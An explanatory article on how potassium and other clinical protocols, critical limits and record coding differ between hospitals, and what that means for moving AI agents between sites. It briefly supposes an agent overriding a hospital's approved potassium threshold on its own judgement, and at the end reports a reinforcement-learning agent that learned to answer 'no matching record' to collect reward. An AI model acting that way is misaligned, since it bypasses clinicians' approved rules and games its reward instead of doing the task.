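# Why clinical automation varies across hospitals and specialties, and whether AI agents transfer between them

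## What does it mean to automate a clinical task and move the automation to another hospital?

Clinical automation is the use of software to carry out some or all steps of a patient care task. The software may warn staff that a patient is getting worse, calculate a drug dose, or place an order that a doctor would otherwise have typed. Hospitals have used simple programs of this kind for decades. More recently, developers have begun building AI agents for the same work, which are language models that pursue a goal over several steps by calling tools, such as a search of a patient's record. Developers usually build and test a system at one site (a hospital, clinic or health system). Using it at any other site is called a transfer.

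Automation is harder to transfer between hospitals because tasks with the same name often differ from place to place. Responding to a low potassium result is one example. Potassium is a mineral in the blood that the heart needs to beat regularly. The normal range is roughly 3.5 to 5.0 millimoles per litre (mmol/L, numerically the same for potassium as the mEq/L often used in American documents), and levels too far above or below it can kill. Suppose a hospital inpatient's blood test shows a level of 3.3. Someone has to notice, decide whether to give potassium and how much, give it, and check that it worked.

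### Six parts of one task

Hospital staff can do all this without spelling out how, but programmers have to spell it out. *Implementation and evaluation of a nurse-centered computerized potassium regulation protocol* (Hoekstra, Vogelzang and colleagues, 2010) describes GRIP-II, a program that managed potassium in two intensive care units (ICUs) at a university hospital in Groningen, the Netherlands. We can identify six parts of the task from this description.

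1. The trigger is the event that starts the task. In Groningen it was a new potassium measurement, about six times a day for each patient.
2. The information used is whatever the decision depends on. GRIP-II fetched the latest potassium and creatinine (a blood marker of kidney function) from the hospital's computer system. The nurse typed in how much urine the patient had passed in six hours and whether a machine was standing in for the kidneys.
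3. The rule turns that information into a decision. GRIP-II aimed for 3.8 to 4.5 mmol/L, moved that range down by 0.2 for patients with badly impaired kidneys, and set the dose by a sliding scale.
4. The actions permitted are the things the system or the member of staff may actually do. GRIP-II could recommend a pump rate and a time for the next blood sample. The nurse set the pump, and nurses and doctors could overrule the advice.
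5. The person who takes over deals with cases beyond the procedure. Below 2.8 or above 6.0, GRIP-II prompted the nurse to notify the attending physician.
6. The patients are the people for whom staff do the task this way. In Groningen that meant everyone in the two units until they were well enough to eat their own meals.

A hospital can change any of these parts of a task and keep the task's name. Houston Methodist's *ICU Electrolyte Replacement Orders with NORMAL Magnesium Supplementation* (2021) excludes people with kidney failure unless the prescriber specifies otherwise, and staff must stop the protocol if a patient's kidneys begin to fail during treatment. GRIP-II, in Groningen, included such patients and lowered the target. The hand-over also differs. On Munson Healthcare's *Electrolyte Replacement Order*, a form for an outpatient infusion clinic, the pharmacy notifies the physician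 when potassium is below 3.

Sometimes no document records how part of a task is actually done. *Examination of Electrolyte Replacements in the ICU Utilizing MIMIC-III Dataset*, a study of past ICU records, found that replacement orders clustered around 7 a.m. and, to a lesser degree, 6 p.m. Those peaks matched staff shift changes better than they matched anything about the patients. If shift changes explain the peaks, the start of a new shift often triggered the orders, and software triggered by every low electrolyte result would change the practice as well as automate it.

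Clinicians often replace potassium because it is below the level they want, even when it isn't low by the laboratory's standard. *Guiding Efficient, Effective, and Patient-Oriented Electrolyte Replacement in Critical Care* (Prasad, Mandyam and colleagues, 2022) examined records from three University of Pennsylvania hospitals and found that clinicians ordered 73% of potassium replacements while the level was within or above the reference range.

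The name does fix the goal, which is to bring potassium up to an acceptable level. *MedAgentBench* (Jiang, Black and colleagues, 2025), a set of 300 tasks for AI agents to attempt in a simulated hospital record system, illustrates what the name leaves out. Its potassium instruction, worded as a clinician might type it, is to check the patient's latest level and order replacement potassium if the level is below a threshold, which the template leaves blank. The dosing instructions and the codes for the drug and the blood test are supplied separately as "context", which the hospital's system administrators are meant to maintain. The paper explains that many hospitals configure their record systems in their own way and that the preferred brand or formulation of a drug may differ between hospitals.

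### Where a hospital keeps its version of the task

The electronic health record (EHR) is the software that stores patients' records and lets staff place orders and write notes. For the patient with a potassium of 3.3, it holds the potassium result, the kidney tests and the list of current drugs, and staff use it to order potassium. The rule for ordering potassium is usually in a protocol, a written local procedure that sets out what to do, at what threshold and on whose authority. Many hospitals also build order sets into the EHR. These are prepared groups of orders for common situations, which let a doctor tick boxes instead of writing each order from scratch.

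Hospitals use terms such as "order set" and "standing order" loosely, which can hide differences in who has the authority to start treatment. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the largest public health insurance programmes in the United States, explains the difference in *A-0457* (2013), part of its manual for hospital inspectors. An order set may be only a menu of possible orders, in which case nothing happens until a doctor or another qualified practitioner creates the order. But if hospital policy lets a nurse start treatment without a prior order for that patient, CMS treats the arrangement as a standing order, whatever the hospital calls it. CMS gives the example of an order set that includes a protocol for nurses to start potassium replacement.

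For a standing order, a hospital must write specific criteria for starting it, get approval from its medical staff and its nursing and pharmacy leaders, and review the order regularly. The order must be consistent with national guidelines, but it need not copy a national template. The American Medical Association confirmed in *Are standing orders for routine care prohibited?* (2026) that these conditions still apply. Federal rules therefore require a hospital to adopt its own standing order before its nurses can start potassium on their own, but they let the hospital set the numbers. An agent that opened a "potassium order set" at two hospitals might find a menu for a doctor to choose from at one and a procedure that a nurse may start immediately at the other.

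A program from outside also needs a way to access the record. FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources) is a standard format and interface for exchanging health records between programs. The US government's fact sheet *What Is FHIR?* (2019) says the exchange works regardless of how each system stores its data. The standard breaks a record into units called resources. In the *MedAgentBench* environment, for example, a potassium result is an "Observation" and a drug order is a "MedicationRequest". The *FHIR Specification* from HL7, the body that maintains the standard, describes a base set of resources for the information most systems share and a mechanism for local extensions. With FHIR, a program can request the latest potassium result from many different EHRs in much the same form. The protocol then determines whether a result of 3.3 calls for treatment, and by whom.

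### Fixed rules, predictive models and AI agents

GRIP-II belongs to the oldest kind of automation, in which people write the rule and a computer applies it. The program took over the arithmetic and part of the information gathering, and left the nurse to operate the pump. It also shifted work away from doctors, whose formal involvement in potassium control fell from 1.3 times per patient per day to 0.04. Hoekstra and colleagues compared 775 patients before the change with 1,435 after it. The share of potassium readings below 3.5 fell from 2.4% to 1.7%, and the share above 5.0 fell from 7.4% to 4.8%. The rule may not explain all of this improvement, because nurses were also taking slightly more blood samples (5.9 a day, up from 5.3) and the study had no comparable unit without the program over the same months. A fixed rule is convenient to transfer because staff at another hospital can read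 it, see that it aims for 3.8 to 4.5, and change the numbers.

A predictive model gets its rule from past records. The system that Prasad and colleagues built takes in 52 facts about an ICU patient and, every six hours, estimates the outcome of each option: no potassium, oral potassium, intravenous potassium, or both, at various doses. The team defined a good outcome by setting penalties for levels outside the reference range and for the cost of treatment. The model learned the rest from 7,000 past hospital visits. It recommended potassium 61.7% less often than clinicians had given it. The model supplies the rule and is designed to leave the final decision to a clinician, but nobody can open it and correct a threshold by hand. Along with the physiology, it may have learned whatever was peculiar to three Philadelphia hospitals between 2010 and 2015.

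AI agents take over more parts of a task. Ardic (2026), in a review, distinguishes clinical agents by their ability to plan towards a goal, use tools, and adapt to intermediate results. For the patient with a potassium of 3.3, an agent in *MedAgentBench* would work roughly as follows. It reads the clinician's instruction and the hospital's context, then searches for the patient's potassium results using the code from that context. The record system returns the raw data. The agent picks out the latest value, compares it with the threshold, works out the dose from the instructions, sends an order, and reports back to the clinician. Jiang and colleagues allowed the agent at most eight rounds of interaction. *PhysicianBench* (2026), a later test, uses a similar loop in which the model receives the instruction and the complete history of its steps at every turn before it chooses the next tool.

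The agent chooses what to look up, applies the rule and takes the action. It receives the rule as text, so moving the agent to another hospital could in principle be as easy as giving it that hospital's written rule, provided that one exists and is complete.

The hospital decides separately how much the agent may do. *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2025) sorts medical language models by what people permit them to do. At one level, a model may only make recommendations. At the next, it may gather earlier results, draft an order and queue it for a person to sign. A hospital could use the same model at either level, whatever the task. Ardic likewise treats human oversight as a safeguard of the deployment rather than an ability of the agent, so a hospital has to supply the person who takes over. The review also found relatively little prospective evidence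 from routine care for any type of agent.

### Competence, behaviour and outcome

Whether an automation transfers involves three questions that can have different answers. Competence is whether the system can do this kind of work at all, such as finding the right potassium value, applying a dosing rule correctly and producing a valid order. Behaviour is which actions it takes for which patients. Outcome is how those patients fare. *MedAgentBench* mainly measures competence. Its graders checked each order against a correct solution for the rule supplied. The orders were never carried out, because the software only confirmed that they were readable and returned a message to the agent saying they had gone through.

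A program's behaviour can change while its competence stays the same, sometimes intentionally. In the plan for a later trial in Groningen, *Computer guided normal-low versus normal-high potassium control in critically ill patients*, GRIP-II aims for 4.0 mmol/L in one group of patients and 4.5 in the other. Changing this setting does not make the program less able in either group.

In the reverse case, an agent's behaviour stays the same and becomes wrong, which can happen within a single hospital. In July 2025, the general ICU at Guy's and St Thomas' in London lowered its threshold for giving intravenous potassium from 4.5 to 3.6 mmol/L. Bhalla, Mizori and colleagues (2026), in *Restrictive Potassium Supplementation Strategy in a General Intensive Care Unit*, audited one week from before the change and one from after. For a patient at 4.0 mmol/L, starting a dose followed the guideline in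 May but went against it by September. An agent that had learned the unit's practice in May and reproduced it perfectly in September, on the same EHR, would have been just as competent, but its orders for that patient would now have been wrong.

This happens between hospitals without anyone changing a rule. Under the Houston Methodist ICU orders, a patient with a potassium level of 4.0 gets no potassium and a repeat test in the morning. At the same level, GRIP-II would normally have kept the potassium pump running at its average rate from the previous eight hours.

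The route matters as well as the threshold. The London unit gives intravenous potassium only through a central line, a catheter that ends in a large vein, and never through an ordinary drip in the arm. Houston Methodist's *Outpatient Electrolyte Replacement* (2026) includes doses for an arm drip, for patients who cannot swallow tablets or liquid. Both policies can be right because the solutions differ in strength. London's standard syringe holds 20 mmol in 50 mL and Houston's outpatient bag holds 10 mmol in 100 mL, so London's solution is four times as concentrated, and concentrated potassium can damage a small vein. If an agent moved from Houston to London and ordered potassium through an arm drip using London's syringes, an order that was sound in Houston would become dangerous.

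Whether different behaviour leads to different outcomes depends on the patients. *Potassium Supplementation and Prevention of Atrial Fibrillation After Cardiac Surgery* (2024) reports the TIGHT K trial, which compared the same two thresholds, 4.5 and 3.6, in 1,690 people who had heart bypass surgery in Britain and Germany. Atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, occurred in 26.2% of the 4.5 group and 27.8% of the 3.6 group. With the lower threshold, the confidence interval for the difference ran from 2.6 percentage points fewer cases to 5.9 more, within the trial's preset 10-point margin. Two hospitals could therefore treat a potassium level of 4.0 in opposite ways and see similar results in these patients, though the interval does not rule out a modest harm from the lower threshold.

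By contrast, a Danish trial found a benefit from raising potassium in a different group, people with implanted defibrillators, which shock the heart out of a dangerous rhythm. In *Increasing the Potassium Level in Patients at High Risk for Ventricular Arrhythmias*, Jøns, Zheng and colleagues (2025) studied 1,200 of these patients, half of whom received treatment to raise their potassium to between 4.5 and 5.0. Over a median of about three years, 22.7% of the treated half died, were hospitalized unexpectedly for heart failure or a rhythm disorder, or had a dangerous rhythm or a justified shock, compared with 29.2% of the others. The treatment was long-term and used supplements, drugs and dietary advice, so the trial does not establish what to infuse in an ICU, but it does give doctors a reason to aim higher for a patient with a defibrillator.

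Outcomes can also change while a system's own behaviour stays the same, because people decide whether to follow its advice. Nurses in Groningen set the pump to exactly the rate GRIP-II recommended only 18% of the time in its first week, but more than 95% of the time after five weeks.

A written threshold also doesn't always settle what the correct behaviour is. The London guideline lets clinicians use their judgement to choose a higher target, for instance for patients at high risk of ventricular arrhythmia. After the change, 77 of the 202 doses that Bhalla and colleagues counted still began at 3.6 or above. Some were probably deliberate and some may have been old habit, but it is impossible to tell which from the audit. An agent that kept strictly to 3.6 would have differed from the staff on all 77, and someone would have had to review each patient to find out which decision was right.

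## How far do written procedures for the same task differ between hospitals?

Insulin protocols are simple to compare because each turns a patient's blood glucose readings into a number of units. In *Intensive insulin therapy in critical care* (2007), Wilson and colleagues calculated how much insulin the same sample patient with high blood glucose would receive under twelve infusion protocols. The amounts ranged from 27 to 115 units, with a mean of 66.7. The protocols differed in how staff started the infusion, whether they gave a large first dose, how much arithmetic they had to do, and how they adjusted the rate as glucose neared the target.

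These were calculations on paper. In practice, the gap in insulin given would probably be smaller, because glucose would fall faster under the protocol that gives the most insulin, and nurses would then slow the infusion. An agent that used one hospital's protocol at another could still get the dose badly wrong until the next few glucose readings corrected it.

### When the laboratory has to phone

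More recent surveys cover critical limits, the thresholds beyond which a result is so dangerous that the laboratory must urgently contact a clinician. US hospitals must have a policy for these calls to gain accreditation, but they set the limits themselves. *Visualization of Critical Limits and Critical Values Facilitates Interpretation* (2025) compares lists from 50 major US medical centres with surveys from the early 1990s. In 2024 the lower limit for potassium ranged from 2.5 to 3.0 mmol/L and the upper limit from 5.9 to 7.0. In 1990 the ranges were 2.5 to 3.6 and 5.0 to 8.0. A potassium result of 3.3 would therefore have prompted a call from at least one hospital in 1990 but from none of the 2024 group.

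Hospitals agree less about some other tests. In the same 2024 lists, the limit for lactate, which rises when tissues run short of oxygen, ranged from 2 to 8 mmol/L. Sixteen of the 50 centres listed no cardiac marker.

*Critical Decision Thresholds for Urgent Physician Notification of Point-of-Care Testing Results* (2026) draws on lists from 417 US hospitals of the test results that require an urgent call to a physician. Doctors use the INR, which measures how slowly blood clots, to adjust doses of the blood thinner warfarin. The upper INR limit ranged from 3 to 8 across 403 hospitals. This range overstates the disagreement, because only one hospital phoned at 3 and 316 waited until at least 5. Disagreement about low glucose on a bedside meter was more widespread. The American Diabetes Association says the brain begins to suffer below 54 mg/dL. Of the 73 hospitals that listed a limit, 15 used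 exactly 54 and seven used a higher one, but 18 waited until glucose fell to 45 or lower.

Rules for reporting the same test result can differ by time of day. According to *A New Perspective to Longstanding Challenges with Outpatient Hyperkalemia*, a review of high potassium in outpatients, Ontario's guidelines tell laboratories to report a potassium between 6.2 and 6.6 only from 8 a.m. to 8 p.m. In Calgary, the laboratory notifies the clinician of anything above 6.2 at any hour. If a result of 6.4 came in at 10 p.m., the laboratory would alert a doctor that night in Calgary and the next morning in Ontario.

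Staff don't always know their own hospital's limits. *Baseline assessment of staff perception of critical value practices in government hospitals* covers five hospitals in Kuwait, whose upper limits for potassium ranged from 6.2 to 6.6. Of the 84 staff who answered the question, 64 gave their hospital's limit correctly, but at the hospital that used 6.2, only 3 of 14 did. An agent that learned the limit by watching staff there might learn the wrong value.

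### One patient under four potassium rules

A critical limit settles only whether somebody makes a call. A replacement protocol also has to settle the dose, the route and the next blood test, so there is more room for hospitals to differ. Take the patient from the previous section with a potassium of 3.3, and start with the rule in MedAgentBench. Its dosing instructions are to order 10 mEq of potassium by mouth for every 0.1 below 3.5, with a repeat blood test at 8 a.m. the next day. The calculation is:

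(3.5 − 3.3) ÷ 0.1 × 10 mEq = 20 mEq

For the same patient, Houston Methodist's *Acute Care Electrolyte Replacement* (2026), the order set for general wards, sets the dose at 40 mEq. Its *ICU/IMU Electrolyte Protocol with NORMAL Magnesium Replacement* (2026), for intensive and intermediate care, sets it at 60 mEq. At the outpatient infusion clinic, the dose is again 20 mEq. The table applies all four rules to four potassium levels. It illustrates how software would behave under different instructions and is not treatment advice.

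| Potassium (mEq/L) | MedAgentBench | Houston Methodist, outpatient | Houston Methodist, ward | Houston Methodist, ICU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 | Nothing | Nothing | 20 mEq, oral or intravenous; retest 8 hours after dose | 20 mEq, oral or intravenous; retest 8 hours after dose |
| 3.3 | 20 mEq, oral; retest next morning | 20 mEq, oral or intravenous | 40 mEq, oral or intravenous; retest 8 hours after dose | 60 mEq, oral or intravenous; retest 8 hours after dose |
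| 3.1 | 40 mEq, oral; retest next morning | 40 mEq, oral or intravenous | 60 mEq, intravenous only; retest 2 hours after dose | 80 mEq, intravenous only; retest 2 hours after dose |
| 2.9 | 60 mEq, oral; retest next morning | 40 mEq, oral or intravenous; contact clinician | 60 mEq, intravenous only; retest 2 hours after dose; notify physician | 80 mEq, intravenous only; retest 2 hours after dose; notify physician |

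The three Houston columns come from one organisation, but their doses at 3.3 differ by a factor of three. Staff must stop the ICU protocol when a patient leaves intensive or intermediate care, so the right dose for the same test result can fall from 60 to 40 on the day the patient changes wards. An agent would need the patient's current ward as well as the hospital to select the right dose.

No single correction would make the MedAgentBench rule match any of the others. At a potassium of 3.3, it gives half the ward dose. At 2.9, it gives the same dose as the ward by a different route, and more than the outpatient clinic does. It also has no maximum dose and no point at which the agent must call a doctor. At 2.4, every centre in the 2024 survey that lists potassium would phone somebody, but the rule gives 110 mEq by mouth and a blood test in the morning.

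The rules also differ in which patients they cover. The MedAgentBench instruction includes no check of the kidneys, which remove excess potassium. The outpatient protocol at Houston Methodist applies only when creatinine is below 1.5 mg/dL. *Safety of a Nurse-Driven Standardized Potassium Replacement Protocol in Critically Ill Patients* (Conley, Rich and Montero, 2021) describes a hospital where intensive care nurses may use the protocol up to a creatinine of 2. The Houston ICU protocol also excludes people with chronic heart failure unless the prescriber specifies otherwise.

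Even with the right document, an agent could make mistakes by reading it too literally. In the ward order set, the heading for the lowest band is potassium "LESS than 3.2 mEq/dL", where the unit should be mEq/L. A nurse would read it as mEq/L. A decilitre is a tenth of a litre, so a program that converted the units would compare each patient's potassium with a threshold of 32 mEq/L. Every patient, including those with normal potassium, would fall into the lowest band, and the program would order 60 mEq intravenously for all of them.

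### Why hospitals write different rules

Some differences follow from what the pharmacy stocks. Houston Methodist's formulary, its list of approved drugs, includes potassium as tablets, liquid, powder and two strengths of intravenous solution. The MedAgentBench task supplies the code for only one product. Shortages can also change a protocol. In autumn 2024, Hurricane Helene shut a Baxter factory in North Carolina that made about 60% of the intravenous fluids used in the United States. In their guidance, pharmacists urged hospitals to give patients fluids and electrolytes by mouth where they could. An agent that had learned from the previous summer's orders would have kept ordering intravenous fluids that the hospital was trying to save.

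Staffing limits how demanding a protocol can be. *Designing and implementing insulin infusion protocols and order sets* puts the work of monitoring glucose and adjusting an insulin infusion at about five minutes per patient per hour. With twelve patients on infusions, that would take up all of one nurse's time. A hospital that can't spare the nurse has reason to choose a protocol with fewer checks, whatever its specialists would prefer. (Staffing also affects what happens after an automated order, which a later section takes up.)

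Local history also affects procedures. In December 2024 the laboratories at Virginia Commonwealth University (VCU) lowered their upper critical limit for potassium from above 6.1 to above 5.9. According to VCU's notice to staff, *Potassium* (2024), the change brought the limit into line with current practice and with an order panel in Epic, the hospital's record software, which already classed anything above 5.9 as severe. Until then, a patient at 6.0 could qualify for urgent treatment under the panel without the laboratory having to phone anyone.

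Hospitals also consult their own specialists. *Critical Potassium Threshold Change* (Pessin and Chapman, 2025) announced a similar cut at the University of Chicago, from above 6.2 to 6.0 or higher. Pessin directs the main clinical laboratory there, and Chapman heads the kidney specialists. *The effect of laboratory critical value reporting on patient management*, a study of Thailand's largest referral hospital, recommends using published national standards as the benchmark and having clinicians at each centre adjust them.

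Specialists who look at the same patient often disagree. For *Don't stop the heart*, a preprint from June 2026, a panel of clinicians wrote a potassium guideline and applied it to 20 difficult cases. When 54 other clinicians reviewed the results, they agreed at least somewhat with the recommended management in 66.8% of the cases they evaluated. Another panel might well have written a different guideline. In the same study, the accuracy of GPT-5-Chat, an OpenAI model since superseded, rose from 45% to 65% when it received the guideline. The improvement presumably came partly from the medical information in the guideline and partly from the scoring panel's own preferences, which the guideline also described.

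Finally, insurers and national health systems decide which treatments they will pay for. These decisions affect procedures for cancer drugs much more than procedures for potassium, which is cheap.

### Which differences are justified?

Researchers have argued about this kind of variation since 1973, when Wennberg and Gittelsohn published *Small Area Variations in Health Care Delivery*. They divided Vermont into 13 areas according to which hospital residents used, and compared how often people had common operations. The yearly rate of tonsil removal ranged from 13 per 10,000 people in the lowest area to 151 in the highest. Sore throats were unlikely to vary that much across Vermont, so Wennberg and Gittelsohn pointed instead to the supply of doctors and beds, and to doctors' differing beliefs about operations whose value nobody had firmly established.

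Wennberg later used the term "unwarranted variation" for differences that illness, patients' preferences and medical evidence cannot explain. Variation is warranted when two hospitals treat people differently because the patients or their preferences differ. The Vermont study counted operations and did not compare written rules, but the distinction applies to protocols too. A lower dose for patients with failing kidneys is warranted. It is much harder to justify medically why one hospital phones about a glucose of 54 and another waits until it falls to 45, though a hospital might reply that too many calls teach staff to ignore them.

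*Practice Patterns and Outcomes of Potassium Repletion Thresholds during Critical Illness* (Bosch, Vail and colleagues, 2024) provides direct evidence on potassium from the records of 190,490 patients in 88 American intensive care units. In some units, the share of patients treated jumped when potassium fell below a particular level, most often 3.5 or 4.0. The researchers compared patients just above and just below their unit's threshold. These patients are nearly alike, so treatment is the likely reason for any difference in how they fare. Falling below the threshold raised the share of patients who received potassium by 36.4 percentage points in units that used 4.0 and by 39.1 points in units that used 3.5. The other outcomes measured did not change at either threshold.

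On this evidence, the difference between thresholds of 3.5 and 4.0 looks mostly unwarranted for the average intensive care patient. The comparison covers only people close to the threshold, so it doesn't show that giving potassium at 2.9 is useless. It also averages over many kinds of patient, and the Danish trial described earlier gives a reason to aim for higher potassium in people with implanted defibrillators.

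Bosch and colleagues also identified 22 units with no sharp threshold, where the chance of treatment rose steadily as potassium fell. Patients in these units were about as likely to receive potassium as patients in the 22 units with a clear threshold (36.4% against 33.5%). An agent needs a rule, so someone would have to choose one before a unit like this could use an agent. That choice would change which patients receive potassium, even if the number treated stayed the same.

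An agent has to follow a hospital's rule even when the rule is unwarranted, because a standing order needs the hospital's approval. An agent that decided 4.0 was needlessly high and used 3.5 might be right about the medicine, but it would be acting on a rule that nobody at the hospital had approved. It would be better for someone to bring the evidence to the people who can change the rule.

### Adapting a standard or enforcing it

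In *Standardization in Action* (1997), a study of protocols for resuscitation and cancer treatment, the sociologists Stefan Timmermans and Marc Berg argued that a standard works across many places only because people in each place adjust it, and adjust their own work around it. Staff skip a step that makes no sense for a particular patient, wait for a late test result, or relax a limit slightly to keep a treatment on course. Timmermans and Berg called the result "local universality". In their view, a protocol that allowed no such adjustments would soon break down. This is a reason to doubt that hospitals could simply adopt one good protocol and use an agent that had learned it anywhere, even if much of the current variation is unwarranted.

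If this is right, it is a serious problem for automation, because an agent that follows the protocol exactly would miss the unwritten adjustments that made it workable.

The best-known evidence on the other side is *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU* (Pronovost et al., 2006), which reported on 103 intensive care units in Michigan that adopted the same five practices for central lines, such as washing hands and cleaning the skin with chlorhexidine. The average infection rate fell from 7.7 per 1,000 days of catheter use to 1.4 after 16 to 18 months, which suggests that leaving these practices to local discretion had not helped patients.

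The study had no comparison group, though, and a later English programme modelled on it, *Matching Michigan* (2013), makes the result harder to interpret. Infections also fell sharply in England, but Bion and colleagues concluded that the fall was probably part of a wider trend that the programme had not caused. The Michigan units also standardised steps such as hand washing, which suit every patient, whereas the right dose of potassium depends on the kidneys, the heart and the type of drip. The case for one national rule is therefore stronger for hand washing than for a dose.

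Nurses using Groningen's potassium program came to follow its advice almost exactly, which leaves little room for the constant adjustment that Timmermans and Berg described. But the program was designed around those nurses' work, so much of the adjustment may have happened before they started using it.

Clinicians at Intermountain Healthcare, a hospital group based in Utah, agreed on a shared protocol as a starting point, departed from it when a patient needed something else, and recorded the departures (James and Savitz, 2011, *How Intermountain Trimmed Health Care Costs Through Robust Quality Improvement Efforts*). If many doctors changed the same step, the group had reason to revise it. This approach would suit an AI agent reasonably well, since software can apply the shared protocol consistently and log every override, but someone would have to read the log.

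### Watson for Oncology

IBM's Watson for Oncology was a large-scale test of exporting one hospital's judgement. It read details of a patient's cancer and sorted treatments into "recommended", "for consideration" and "not recommended". Oncologists at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York trained it, and IBM sold it to hospitals in several countries. In a 2017 investigation for the health news site STAT, *IBM pitched its Watson supercomputer as a revolution in cancer care*, Ross and Swetlitz reported that its advice relied heavily on the New York doctors' own preferences. Andrew Seidman, one of the trainers, defended this bias, saying it rested on vast experience.

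Hospitals abroad usually tested the system by counting how often its advice matched what their own doctors chose. The results varied enormously:

- In India, Somashekhar and colleagues (2018), in *Watson for Oncology and breast cancer treatment recommendations*, compared it with a hospital's panel of specialists on 638 breast cancers. The panel's choice was among Watson's recommended or considered treatments in 93% of cases.
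- In China, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Concordance Study Between IBM Watson for Oncology and Clinical Practice for Patients with Cancer in China*, found agreement of 96% for ovarian cancer, about 80% for breast and lung cancer, and only 12% for stomach cancer.
- In South Korea, Choi and colleagues (2019), in *Concordance Rate between Clinicians and Watson for Oncology among Patients with Advanced Gastric Cancer*, studied 65 people with stomach cancer. Doctors had chosen a "recommended" treatment for 41.5% of them, and a recommended or considered one for 87.7%.
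- In Denmark, according to Ross and Swetlitz, one hospital dropped the project after its doctors agreed with Watson in only about a third of cases.

These percentages measure agreement with local doctors, who can be wrong. In the Indian study, agreement was 73% with the panel's original decisions and reached 93% only after the panel reviewed the disputed cases again without seeing Watson's advice, partly to account for treatments that had since become available. The gap between the Chinese and Korean results for stomach cancer is also too large to attribute to nationality alone, given that the Korean study was small and the two groups of patients were not matched.

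Choi and colleagues found that Watson and Korean doctors disagreed partly because the national health insurance did not cover some of the treatments Watson recommended. Korean doctors also routinely used S-1, a chemotherapy capsule common in East Asia but never approved in the United States. Watson could therefore be right about the tumour and still recommend a treatment the patient could not afford, while ranking the usual local treatment lower. Better knowledge of cancer would not have fixed this, because the system needed information about Korean insurance coverage and guidelines. Researchers now test AI agents directly on national rules of this sort.

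## How do record systems make the same instruction behave differently?

Two hospitals could adopt the same potassium rule and still get different orders from the same agent, because the agent has to find the patient's latest potassium result before it can apply the rule. A nurse who knows the local record system can do this easily, but the result a program finds depends on how the hospital names, codes, timestamps and stores its results.

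### One search in two hospitals

Suppose the agent uses FHIR to search the record of the patient from the earlier sections, whose potassium is 3.3 mmol/L. It must first identify the patient. Staff usually supply a hospital record number, but FHIR searches use a separate identifier, which the agent must look up. *GRASP* (2026), which describes a way for agents to build reusable instructions from their own failures, lists this step as a source of errors in MedAgentBench. These errors included putting the record number straight into the search for a blood test, and removing the number's first letter and searching with the rest.

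The agent then needs a code for the test. LOINC is an international catalogue of codes for laboratory tests and other measurements, and its code for potassium in serum or plasma (the liquid part of blood) is 2823-3. The first hospital's laboratory attaches this code to every such result. The agent requests the patient's results under 2823-3, newest first, and gets 3.3.

The second hospital uses only its own codes. At 9:30 a.m. its record holds these results for the same patient (an invented example):

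| Name in the record | Sample taken | Result filed | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| K, plasma | 6:00 | 9:10 | 3.3 mmol/L |
| Potassium, urine | 7:00 | 9:20 | 41 mmol/L |
| Potassium, blood gas | 8:00 | 8:05 | 3.6 mmol/L |

A search for the code 2823-3 returns nothing. A search for names containing "potassium", sorted by latest filing, returns a urine value of 41, which is normal for urine but too high for the blood of a living patient. An agent that recognised "K" as potassium and ignored the urine test would still have to choose between two results, because the latest is 3.3 by filing time and 3.6 by sampling time. Only 3.3 leads to an order under the MedAgentBench rule.

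The blood gas result arrived within five minutes because it came from a small analyser near the bedside. It is newer than the laboratory's result but not necessarily more accurate. Bedside analysers generally cannot detect burst red cells, which leak potassium into the sample and raise the reading. Some hospitals might let staff dose from this result, while others might want the laboratory's figure. If the patient had come from elsewhere, a scanned letter could also contain a potassium result that a search of laboratory results would miss.

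Units cause more trouble for creatinine than for potassium. Houston Methodist's outpatient protocol sets an upper limit of 1.5 mg/dL, which is about 133 micromoles per litre, the unit European laboratories use. An agent that ignored the unit and compared a European result with 1.5 would exclude practically everyone. If it compared an American result with 133, it would include patients with failing kidneys.

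### What FHIR leaves to each hospital

The agent can send the same search to both hospitals because FHIR standardizes resource types, field names and search syntax. An Observation from either hospital has fields for the code, value, unit, time and status. But the base standard only suggests LOINC for the code field without requiring it, so a hospital may enter a LOINC code, its own code, or both.

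*FHIR-AgentBench* (Lee, Bach and colleagues, 2025) shows that an agent can miss data a hospital has stored under its own codes. The benchmark has 2,931 questions, based on what clinicians want to know, about real patients in MIMIC, a public collection of anonymised records from a Boston hospital, in FHIR format. One question asked when a patient's respiratory rate was first below 23 that day. The agent searched for the standard LOINC code, 9279-1, got an empty list and answered, "No such observation was found today." The record contained a rate of 21, taken at 2 a.m., under the hospital's own code, 220210.

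Hospitals also differ in where they put information. Another test question was how often staff had recorded a patient's ostomy output, the waste that leaves through a surgical opening in the abdomen. The agent searched 98 Procedure resources, found no match and answered 0, but the hospital files these measurements as Observations, and the correct answer was 68. A third agent counted orders for famotidine, a drug that reduces stomach acid, by looking for the drug's name in the order itself. In this dataset the order links to a separate resource that holds the name, so the agent answered 0 when the correct answer was 1. Spelling can vary even within one hospital, where the same sedative appears as both "Lorazepam" and "LORazepam".

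Hospitals can fix the coding problem by mapping each local code to a standard one, but the mapping can also fail. *An Agentic Model Context Protocol Framework for Medical Concept Standardization* (2025), which tests a language model on this work, counts three kinds of failure: no match, a code that does not exist, and a real code for a different concept. The third kind would be the most worrying for a hospital, because the search still returns a result and nobody has a reason to check it.

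Benchmarks can miss this problem when their patient records are standardized. *PhysicianBench*, for example, loads records that already use standard terminologies such as LOINC, so a high score is weak evidence of how an agent would handle a hospital's unmapped codes.

### When an empty answer is right

If a hospital told its agent to distrust every empty list, the agent would also distrust many correct ones. About 24% of the questions in FHIR-AgentBench have no matching data, and Lee and colleagues kept them in deliberately. An agent that always answered "nothing found" would have scored roughly 24%, while OpenAI's o4-mini scored 25% when it wrote its own FHIR search and had one attempt.

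In the study's best setup, which scored 50%, o4-mini worked over several rounds, fetching every resource of a given type for the patient and then writing code to sort through them. This avoids some coding failures, because the agent can see the name "Respiratory Rate" beside the unfamiliar number. It also uses many tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads. The average patient had about 9,000 resources, and a full record came to about 3 million tokens, far more than the models tested could take in at once. The models date from 2025 and newer ones would probably do better, but a search on the wrong code returns nothing however capable the model is.

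Training can make the problem worse. *Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents in Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources (FHIR)* (2026) describes an agent trained with a reward for each correct answer. Of the 424 questions used to check its progress, 110 had no matching record. The agent first learned to answer that there was no matching record, which was the easiest way to get a reward, and only later learned to work with the data.

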